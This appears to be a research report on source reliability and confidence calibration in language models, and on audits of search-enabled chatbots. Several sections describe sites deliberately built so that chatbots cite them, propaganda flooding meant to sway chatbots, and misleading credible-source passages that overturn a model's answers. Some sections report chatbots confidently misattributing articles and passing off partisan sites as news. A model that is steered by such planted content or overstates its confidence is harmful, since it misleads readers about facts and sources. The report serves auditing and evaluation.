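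*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a developer asks a chatbot for a confidence percentage, the answer is just more generated text. Models learn from their training data how people express certainty, but they learn little about how often those people are right. The paper cites evidence that stated confidence tends to be too high and that a model's assessment of itself gets worse on unfamiliar material, which includes news from a three-week-old site.

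The developer can correct stated percentages afterwards. If 70% of the claims that a model rates at 90% turn out to be true, software can replace 90% with 70%. On a portal, a single correction for all content would bring back the problem of pooling, so each origin type needs its own. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) gives some idea of how much labelled data this takes. Its text classifier had a separate confidence threshold for each language, and 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough to set them. But the examples had to resemble the text the system would meet in use. For Moroccan Arabic, thresholds set on one published portion of a data set covered only 80% of cases in another portion, compared with 90% when the same data was split at random. By analogy, a correction fitted to last year's press releases may not suit this year's.

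The remaining method is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which software generates 20 responses to each question, groups them by meaning and finds the largest group. If 14 of the 20 say May, the confidence in May is 70%. This works on any model but takes 20 times as much computation. It's also imprecise at the top of the scale, since 20 matching answers out of 20 are compatible with an underlying rate as low as 86%.

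Agreement measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct. A model that has thoroughly learned the manufacturer's false 20-hour battery figure will repeat it 20 times out of 20.

Methods of measuring a model's confidence don't always agree. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), two open models, Qwen and Gemma, judged whether arguments contained fallacies, and Qwen's stated confidence followed its token probabilities much more consistently than Gemma's did. Telling the models that a human, an AI or both had written the argument barely changed either measure. That is the right response for fallacies, because an argument's logic doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a model should become less confident in a factual claim when told that it came from a content farm.

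A developer should therefore use at least two methods and check that they rank the origins in the same order.

### A test set with known answers

The test needs claims whose truth the developer knows but the model did not learn in training. Dated events from after training ended are suitable, such as factory openings, match results and court rulings. For each event, the developer writes one true claim and one false claim that differ in a single detail, such as whether a plant opened on 6 May or 6 June. The developer should first ask the model each question about these claims without a document, and drop any question on which it does much better than chance, because it can already answer that question unaided.

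Every question then appears under three origins: a news agency, a press office and a content farm. It's tempting to show the identical claim under all three and look for a change in confidence. That would measure whether the label has an effect, but it can't measure calibration, because the claims would be equally accurate under every label and a model that used the labels properly would look miscalibrated. The developer should instead vary how often each origin gets the true version. With 1,000 questions and the portal's figures:

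| Origin shown | True versions | False versions | Correct average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Press office | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Content farm | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Software randomly picks which questions get the false version, and each item appears in a fresh conversation so the model can't compare versions. The developer weights the three groups 60/25/15 to calculate a pooled score.

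The item's wording, length, layout and position in the prompt stay the same under all three origins. Otherwise a model could score well by distrusting advertising language. A second run using each origin's natural style would show whether polished writing overrides what the model knows about the source.

The prompt can give only the source's name and type, or it can add the source's record. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows one way to add the record. Its prompts stated that independent checks had found a source's earlier reports accurate 95% or 55% of the time. The study also used four wordings of the source's report, a sensible precaution against results that depend on one phrase.

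Comparing the two versions helps to show why a model's confidence is wrong. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgement. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in the content farm's claims. If its confidence falls to 50% when the prompt states the farm's record, it had misjudged the farm and needs better information about sources. If its confidence stays at 80%, it isn't using the information, and more source labels in its training data probably won't help.

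The model should also be free to abstain. That creates a loophole if the developer measures calibration only on the answers given, because a model could decline every difficult item and look excellent on the rest. The prompt should therefore ask for a probability on every item and then, separately, whether the model would state the claim as fact. The scoring should tell the model how costly a mistake is. If a correct statement earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong statement loses *k* points, stating the claim pays off when confidence is above:

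*k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 4, the threshold is 80%. The developer should report abstentions separately for each origin, because a model that declines half of everything behaves differently from one that declines only the filler.

When a model has to work out where a claim came from, its confidence in that judgment needs to be checked separately. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found in experiments with word pairs that a model can get better at naming the source of an answer while its confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right. Ordinary calibration tests miss this because they don't measure the model's judgments about where an answer came from.

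To measure what the model absorbed in training, the developer can add the same confidence questions to the fictional claims in the swapped-origin test.

### Confidence when the retrieved pages conflict

Nobody seems to have run this test on portal items, but several groups have measured confidence when a model reads documents of mixed quality. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions from four standard sets, along with three retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. The models reasoned, answered and stated their confidence as a percentage. Averaged over the four sets, calibration error ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 across the models and the two search methods tried. A model that is 85% confident on average and right 40% of the time would have an error of about 0.45.

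Those figures may be somewhat too high, because the scoring counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer's exact text. The models are also small, and errors were much lower, between 0.17 and 0.27, on the one set of yes/no questions.

In a more informative, controlled comparison, the researchers gave two of the models a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be unhelpful. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the models chose one side of the contradiction and their average confidence stayed about the same, but calibration error rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. Passages unrelated to the question raised confidence. The surrounding items on a crowded portal page could therefore raise a model's confidence in a claim they don't mention.

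Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 examples. Each model first judged whether each passage was useful, then answered and gave its confidence. Calibration error fell by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and by 8.0% on other kinds.

One rule behind that training works badly for portals. Under this rule, a model falls back on what it knew before reading when passages contradict each other, because it can't reliably tell which passage is right. This was reasonable in the experiment, where the passages carried no information about their sources. But a model can often tell when it has an origin and a record for each item. If it followed the rule when asked about the new phone, it would discard the newspaper's test and be left with no information about the phone.

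*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search makes agents more overconfident, and contrasts it with running code. A program that fails produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the researchers suggest that agents take finding pages as a sign that their answer is right. This interpretation fits the effect of irrelevant passages in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

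*TimeSeek* (2026), which tested agents on forecasting questions, found that search helped on economics and sport but was often useless or harmful on politics and on science and technology. It also cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. Forecasting is unusual because no page contains the answer yet, but the split by subject is still a reason to include several subjects in a portal test and report each separately.

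### When a credible source is wrong

A forged credit on a portal can mislead a model by attributing a false claim to a trusted source. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers that a model gives with complete consistency hold up when misleading context is added. In their illustration, other AI agents in the conversation all give the same wrong name. The pilot study used 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples, so its confidence, measured by agreement among samples, was 100%. With misleading context added, the model answered only 33.8% of them correctly.

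Separate tests with credible sources had a milder effect. Each prompt contained a passage attributed to a source of low credibility (such as friends), medium credibility (blogs) or high credibility (academic papers or famous news outlets). Some passages attached true facts about the right answer to a wrong one. Others, meant as a distraction, contained only true facts about the wrong answer, stated in an authoritative tone.

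The researchers also wanted to predict which answers would hold up. For each question they wrote about eight related ones, then multiplied the rate of correct answers on the main question by the geometric mean of the rates on the related ones:

score = *p*(main) × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

All the questions tested had a *p*(main) of 1, so the score depended on the related questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after one misleading passage, for the 35% of questions with the lowest scores and the 35% with the highest. Without the passage, every figure was above 99%.

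| Model | Low score | High score | Low score, with reasoning | High score, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 79.2 | 87.2 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 75.2 | 85.4 | 59.3 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 30 billion | 77.8 | 87.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 80.3 | 88.2 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Accuracy was lower for passages from medium- or high-credibility sources than for those from low-credibility sources, especially on the low-scoring questions. Asking the model to reason first made results worse, and much worse for Qwen3. Asking Qwen3 to reconsider its first answer helped, and it then scored 84.1% and 90.2%.

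A credible source name can overturn an answer that looked certain, and the related questions give some warning of where that will happen. The results are less informative about calibration, because Xu and colleagues measured accuracy after the passage but not confidence. A model that switched to the wrong answer but lowered its confidence to 55% might have been responding sensibly to a respected newspaper that happened to be wrong.

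Every passage in the test was misleading, so a model that ignored all documents would have scored nearly 100%. On a portal, the same model would ignore the police statement that the Bridgeton shooting never happened. The paper's training method raises the same concern because it teaches a model to give the same answer whatever the context. With misleading sources, the method raised accuracy on newly learned facts to 63.0%, compared with 41.6% and 35.7% for two ordinary methods. The researchers warn that such training could protect false beliefs from correction.

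*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) varied the stated reliability of a named source that backed a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, describing it as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the source in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases, and Claude in 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. The stated reliability had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B. The researchers don't call this calibration, since they recorded choices and no probabilities. Gemma's steep response isn't necessarily a mistake, because a source that really was right 90% of the time would deserve a lot of deference, and the experiment shows only the cases in which it was wrong.

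### Guessing and abstaining in current models

For the newest commercial models, the best recent figures concern abstention. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a benchmarking firm, asks factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software, and lets the model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is:

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

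The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
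| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

The version matters when comparing these with older results. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy and added new ones, so most models now score lower.

A model with a high rate can still be right most of the time. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and 50% rate imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer right (58%) but only about 5% wrong, because it guessed far less often.

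A high hallucination rate doesn't prove poor calibration either. The scoring subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one (*k* = 1), so the best policy is to answer whenever confidence is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model following this policy might attempt 80 of 100 questions with an average confidence of 80%, get 64 right and 16 wrong, and decline the other 20. Its hallucination rate would be 44%, or 16 wrong answers out of the 36 questions it didn't answer correctly. Determining whether Opus 5.5 is overconfident would require its confidence in each answer, which the rate doesn't include.

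AA-Omniscience also doesn't test source judgement. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the models answer its 3,000 questions without tools, so they have no search results to assess. A model that sensibly declines to answer from memory might still rely on the first content farm that a search returns.

### Calibration after training on mixed text

No published study appears to have measured a model's calibration after training on mixed aggregator text. The nearest experiments each leave out something essential.

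*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on web text with different proportions of incorrect data added. The models still predicted clean test text well when the error rate was high. But the study reports only prediction loss, which doesn't show how confident the models were in particular claims. The incorrect data also had no source labels that a model could have learned to distrust.

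Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained models on labelled sources of differing accuracy, as did the TechNews and BusinessNews experiment. Both studies measured which source a model followed, but not how confident it was.

Higuchi and colleagues measured calibration, but only on the symbols of an invented grammar. Liu and colleagues measured it on real questions after fine-tuning on conflicting passages, but the conflicts were in the prompt, the passages had no named origins, and all the scores were pooled. A model that trusted press releases too much and news agencies too little could still have scored well.

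## Auditing chatbots that search the live web

An outsider who wants to know how ChatGPT or Gemini treats its sources cannot change the model's training or choose the documents in its prompt, as a developer can. The chatbot's search tool picks the pages, the company can change the system at any time, and the outsider sees only an answer with some links. In an audit, the outsider puts a fixed list of questions to several chatbots, saves every answer and citation, and sorts the answers by a rule written in advance.

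### Choosing the claims and wording the questions

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard collected chatbots' answers for an audit that NPR published as *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. One was that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery, which Russia had shelled. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question that asked whether it was true and a leading question that assumed it was, such as why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

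The mix of neutral and leading questions affects that average, because false premises can greatly reduce accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), the four leading models in one part of the study scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions about American and Canadian news. When the researchers changed one detail in each question, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person, Grok 4's score fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. Those models are now several versions old, but the size of the drop is a good reason to report results for neutral and leading questions separately.

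Chatbots' accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one from a list. NPR also cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese than in English, but NPR asked all its own questions in English.

The choice of claims is harder to correct for afterwards. NewsGuard had already investigated every narrative in the NPR audit, so it tested the chatbots only on falsehoods that somebody had checked. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That objection is fair if readers treat the result as an error rate for everyday questions, but it doesn't make the failures harmless.

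The best data on everyday questions come from *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), which covers 24,069 conversations that people had with 12 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in the spring of 2025. Only 9% of the 366,087 citations went to news outlets, and about 19% of those news citations went to outlets with no quality rating. Among citations to rated outlets, the rating was high for 96% of OpenAI's, 92% of Google's and 90% of Perplexity's, so ordinary questions seldom led to an outlet already known to be bad.

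### Recording answers that change

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, yet auditors often ask only once. In the October 2026 test behind Huo's NPR report on a network of imitation local-news sites, 19 of 37 ChatGPT answers (51%) cited the network. With so few questions, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 67%.

Bot Mutiny reports that NPR later ran one question five times. ChatGPT cited the same site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, every time, but only some of the answers repeated the site's claim that its favoured candidate had the most detailed plan on affordability. Five citations in five runs are compatible with a true citation rate as low as 55%, so a serious audit would run every question many times and record the citations and the wording separately.

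Results can also change within weeks. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) quotes *Washington Post* tests of how often chatbots cite the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site that one man controls. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but in the second round it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief.

Companies also react to audits. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Anyone who repeated the published questions would find an improvement that might not extend to other questions, so auditors should keep some of their questions private.

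An auditor has to open each linked page and check whether it contains the claim, because a saved link doesn't prove that the answer came from that page. NPR cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis that examined AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results. The cited sources did not support about one in nine of the summaries' factual claims.

### How the coding rule changes the result

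NPR checked whether each answer began with an accurate yes or no or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It coded an answer as a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete fail if it met none, and "muddled" otherwise. NPR counted muddled answers as failures.

Many of the arguments are about mixed answers. NPR's researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation, but NPR did not count the answer as debunking the claim.

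Google argued that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but do little good when they follow several paragraphs of falsehood. Reporting the muddled answers as a separate category would let readers decide whether to count them as failures.

For its comparison with search engines, NPR used a looser rule and counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Search engines still failed more often than chatbots. AI summaries failed more often than either, although Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives and Bing's did not.

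These comparisons have two weaknesses. The four search engines included Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the average failure rate for search. Google produced a summary for all but three questions, but Bing did so for fewer than half, so NPR could not compare the two on the full set of questions.

A different rule can even reverse a ranking. Suzgun and colleagues recorded both whether a model flagged the altered detail and whether it then gave the right answer:

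| Model | False premises flagged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

An auditor would rank Gemini first and Grok last by number of warnings, but would rank Grok first by number of correct answers, because Grok's search often found the right facts even when it had not detected the trap.

Audits tend to report the highest failure rates when they define failure broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union also combined several kinds of fault in their 2025 audit of four assistants in 14 languages. Their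 toolkit reports that 45% of answers had at least one "significant issue", meaning one that could materially mislead the user.

### Citing the copy instead of the original

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested in February 2025 whether eight search tools could trace a passage to its publisher. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, making 1,600 queries. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

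The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer.

Some tools linked to syndicated copies of articles on portals such as Yahoo News and AOL. Perplexity Pro did this for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. *USA Today* had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited one of the paper's articles through a copy on Yahoo News. CJR gives examples but no overall count, so this test doesn't show how common such links were.

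The Tow Center asked whether publishers get credit, and by that standard a link to a copy of an article on Yahoo News is a failure. For source reliability, the use of a copy matters only if Yahoo changed the text, or if the reader or the model judges the article by Yahoo's name. An audit of portals should therefore record each cited page's host and original publisher, and whether the host changed the text.

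Portals made up a noticeable share of news citations in Yang's data. Yahoo was Perplexity's second most cited news domain, with 2.7% of its news citations. Adding the Chinese portals NetEase (163.com), Sohu and Sina brings the total to 8.2%. The same four sites received at least 3.9% of Google's news citations. Yang's table lists yahoo.com as high-quality, so a press release on Yahoo would count as a high-quality citation, just like a Reuters report there.

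Blocked crawlers were still influencing citations in February 2026, long after the tools in the Tow Center's test had gone out of date. Every question in Suzgun and colleagues' study came from a BBC story, yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers, and Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. Stanford HAI attributes much of the difference to the BBC's restrictions on crawlers and how far each company respects them. When a chatbot can't open the original, it has to use another outlet's account or a copy, which makes tracing more important.

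### Sites that pose as local news

Chatbots were repeating false stories from fake newspapers well before the 2026 elections. In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from a Russian network of 167 sites posing as local news outlets, and about a third of the answers repeated the stories as fact.

NewsGuard's analysts published a new audit in *Politico* in September 2026, this time of partisan American sites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the results. The analysts picked twelve of these sites, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, and put election questions related to them to seven chatbots. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site. That works out at 24 answers per chatbot:

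| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

Each entry in this table is based on 24 answers, so only the gap between the top and the bottom is reasonably reliable. The prompts were about subjects that the chosen sites cover, so 48.2% is not the share of all election answers that cite such sites. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had published much more often in that period.

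Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text. One of the sites, *The Alaska Independent*, belongs to American Independent Media and has no connection with the similarly named *Juneau Independent*, a real local newspaper.

NPR's October test concerned a newer network of 37 websites that VisionHeight, a digital security firm, had identified. Ten of them posed as local news sites, and each of those ten promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. All 37 dated from 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. NPR could not find out who ran them. By 22 October, ChatGPT was citing the sites in about half of its answers to NPR's questions.

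The operator had designed the sites for chatbots. They explicitly allowed AI crawlers, presented many articles as questions and answers, and included a plain-text list of articles for language models. Gemini cited none of the sites in the same test and declined to answer seven of the 37 questions. The sites also did not appear on the first page of Google search results, although one had ranked above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia earlier that month, before Google acted against the site for breaking Google's rules.

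Some products cite The Ballot Brief even more often. In the *Post*'s tests, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of election answers and Copilot in 75%.

None of these three tests shows that the cited pages were false. NPR noted that most of the sites in the network it examined were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. But the answers didn't indicate that the page came from a campaign's supporters rather than a newsroom. Yang's method would probably have missed the problem too, because it recognises news outlets from existing lists, and a five-week-old site is unlikely to be on one.

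### Scarce coverage as a cause of error

Chatbots debunked three quarters of foreign falsehoods in July and cited disguised campaign sites in about half of their answers that autumn. These results are compatible because the audits measured different outcomes, and a chatbot can give an accurate answer while citing a partisan site for it. The search tools also had very different material to work with. News agencies and fact-checkers cover an attack on a world heritage site in Ukraine, but so few outlets cover the affordability plan of a challenger in western Michigan that a website devoted to that candidate may well have the fullest account.

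Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. NPR reports that a working paper by Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR doesn't give the size of the effect. Wack and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

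The same explanation has come up in a dispute about Russian propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported NewsGuard's warning that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was flooding the web with falsehoods to influence chatbots. In a small audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that this manipulation worked, and concluded that chatbots may cite Kremlin-linked sites because nothing better is available. Both explanations can be right, since propagandists can target subjects that few reliable pages cover. Whoever built the Michigan sites seems to have chosen subjects with few competing pages. For five city council candidates covered by one of those sites, ChatGPT cited that site every time.

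*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that four assistants relied heavily on fact-checking sites and that most of the sources they cited were highly credible. In answers about the war in Ukraine, they cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* cites a count of 213 U.S. counties with no local news outlet and another 1,524 with only one. It also compares more than 1,600 imitation local sites with 1,213 surviving daily newspapers. That comparison leaves out weeklies, which are often the only newspaper in a small town.

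A void can also be temporary. On 20 October 2026, a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that chatbots in Forum AI's study made factual errors on 26% of questions about long-standing subjects and 44% of questions about breaking news. The false Bridgeton story was likewise most dangerous before the police denied it.

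The search tool sometimes misses reliable coverage. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, average accuracy was 79.3% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% on those from the other five services. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The figure in the BBC article was 7%, but the model found a figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%.

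In 38.8% of the 1,497 wrong answers across the whole study, the model found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it relied on a related page with different facts. When a model found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer. Training a model to judge sources would not make its search tool find the missing article, but it might help the model notice that it was reading a substitute and say so.

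Scarcity makes bad citations more likely, but the chatbot's response to it also matters. In October, Gemini faced the same scarcity as ChatGPT but cited none of the network's sites, partly by declining to answer. It was still susceptible, as its 41.7% in NewsGuard's audit shows.

An auditor could measure the effect by counting the independent, reliable sources that cover each question before asking it. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 90% of the time when there are several such sources and 30% of the time when there are none. It would score 78% if 80% of the questions are well covered and the rest have no such sources, but 42% if only 20% are well covered. The mix of questions could therefore make the same chatbot look reliable or unreliable. For portals, the auditor would need a set of questions that only one portal item answers, with syndicated copies counted once.

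### Reliability labels beside the links

Since May 2026, a browser extension from NewsGuard (2026) has shown reliability scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. It costs $4.95 a month. For TASS, the Russian state news agency, it shows a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning to use "maximum caution". Neither OpenAI nor Google has built these scores into its chatbot.

The extension labels the links in a chatbot's answer after the answer is written. The model doesn't receive the score, so the label can't improve that answer. It could still change what the reader believes, but NewsGuard's announcement includes no test of that.

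Yang's data give some reason for doubt. In 1,534 comparisons between two answers that both cited news, the quality of the outlets had no significant effect on which answer people preferred. Those people saw no reliability scores, so labels might have made a difference. Developers have clearer reason for concern, because training a model on users' preferences would do little to make it choose better sources.

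Like any site-level rating, the label would also give the same score to a Reuters report and a mattress advertisement on the same portal. The extension covers more than 13,000 sites, but a new site has no score until an analyst reviews it.

NewsGuard's commercial interest now extends beyond selling ratings. In June 2026 it launched a rival chatbot that, it says, draws only on 12,000 publishers vetted by its journalists. NewsGuard advertises this chatbot as free of sites posing as local news, and three months later its analysts reported that fault in other chatbots. That is a good reason for someone independent to repeat the September audit. NPR did the coding in the July audit, and the result was fairly favorable to the chatbots.

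NewsGuard and NPR reported similar failure rates but described them differently. NewsGuard, in announcing the labels, called it "alarming" that leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time. NPR found that chatbots failed to debunk about a quarter of its narratives, but said in its headline that they "did surprisingly well". The two organisations define failure differently, but much of their disagreement is about what a reader should expect from chatbots.

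Two experiments would show whether labeling sources with scores helps. A developer could test the effect on answers by running the same audit with and without the scores in the prompt. Laboratory models do respond to information about sources when it appears there. Researchers could test the effect on readers by showing the same chatbot answers to two randomly chosen groups, with scores beside the links for only one group, and asking both which claims they believe.
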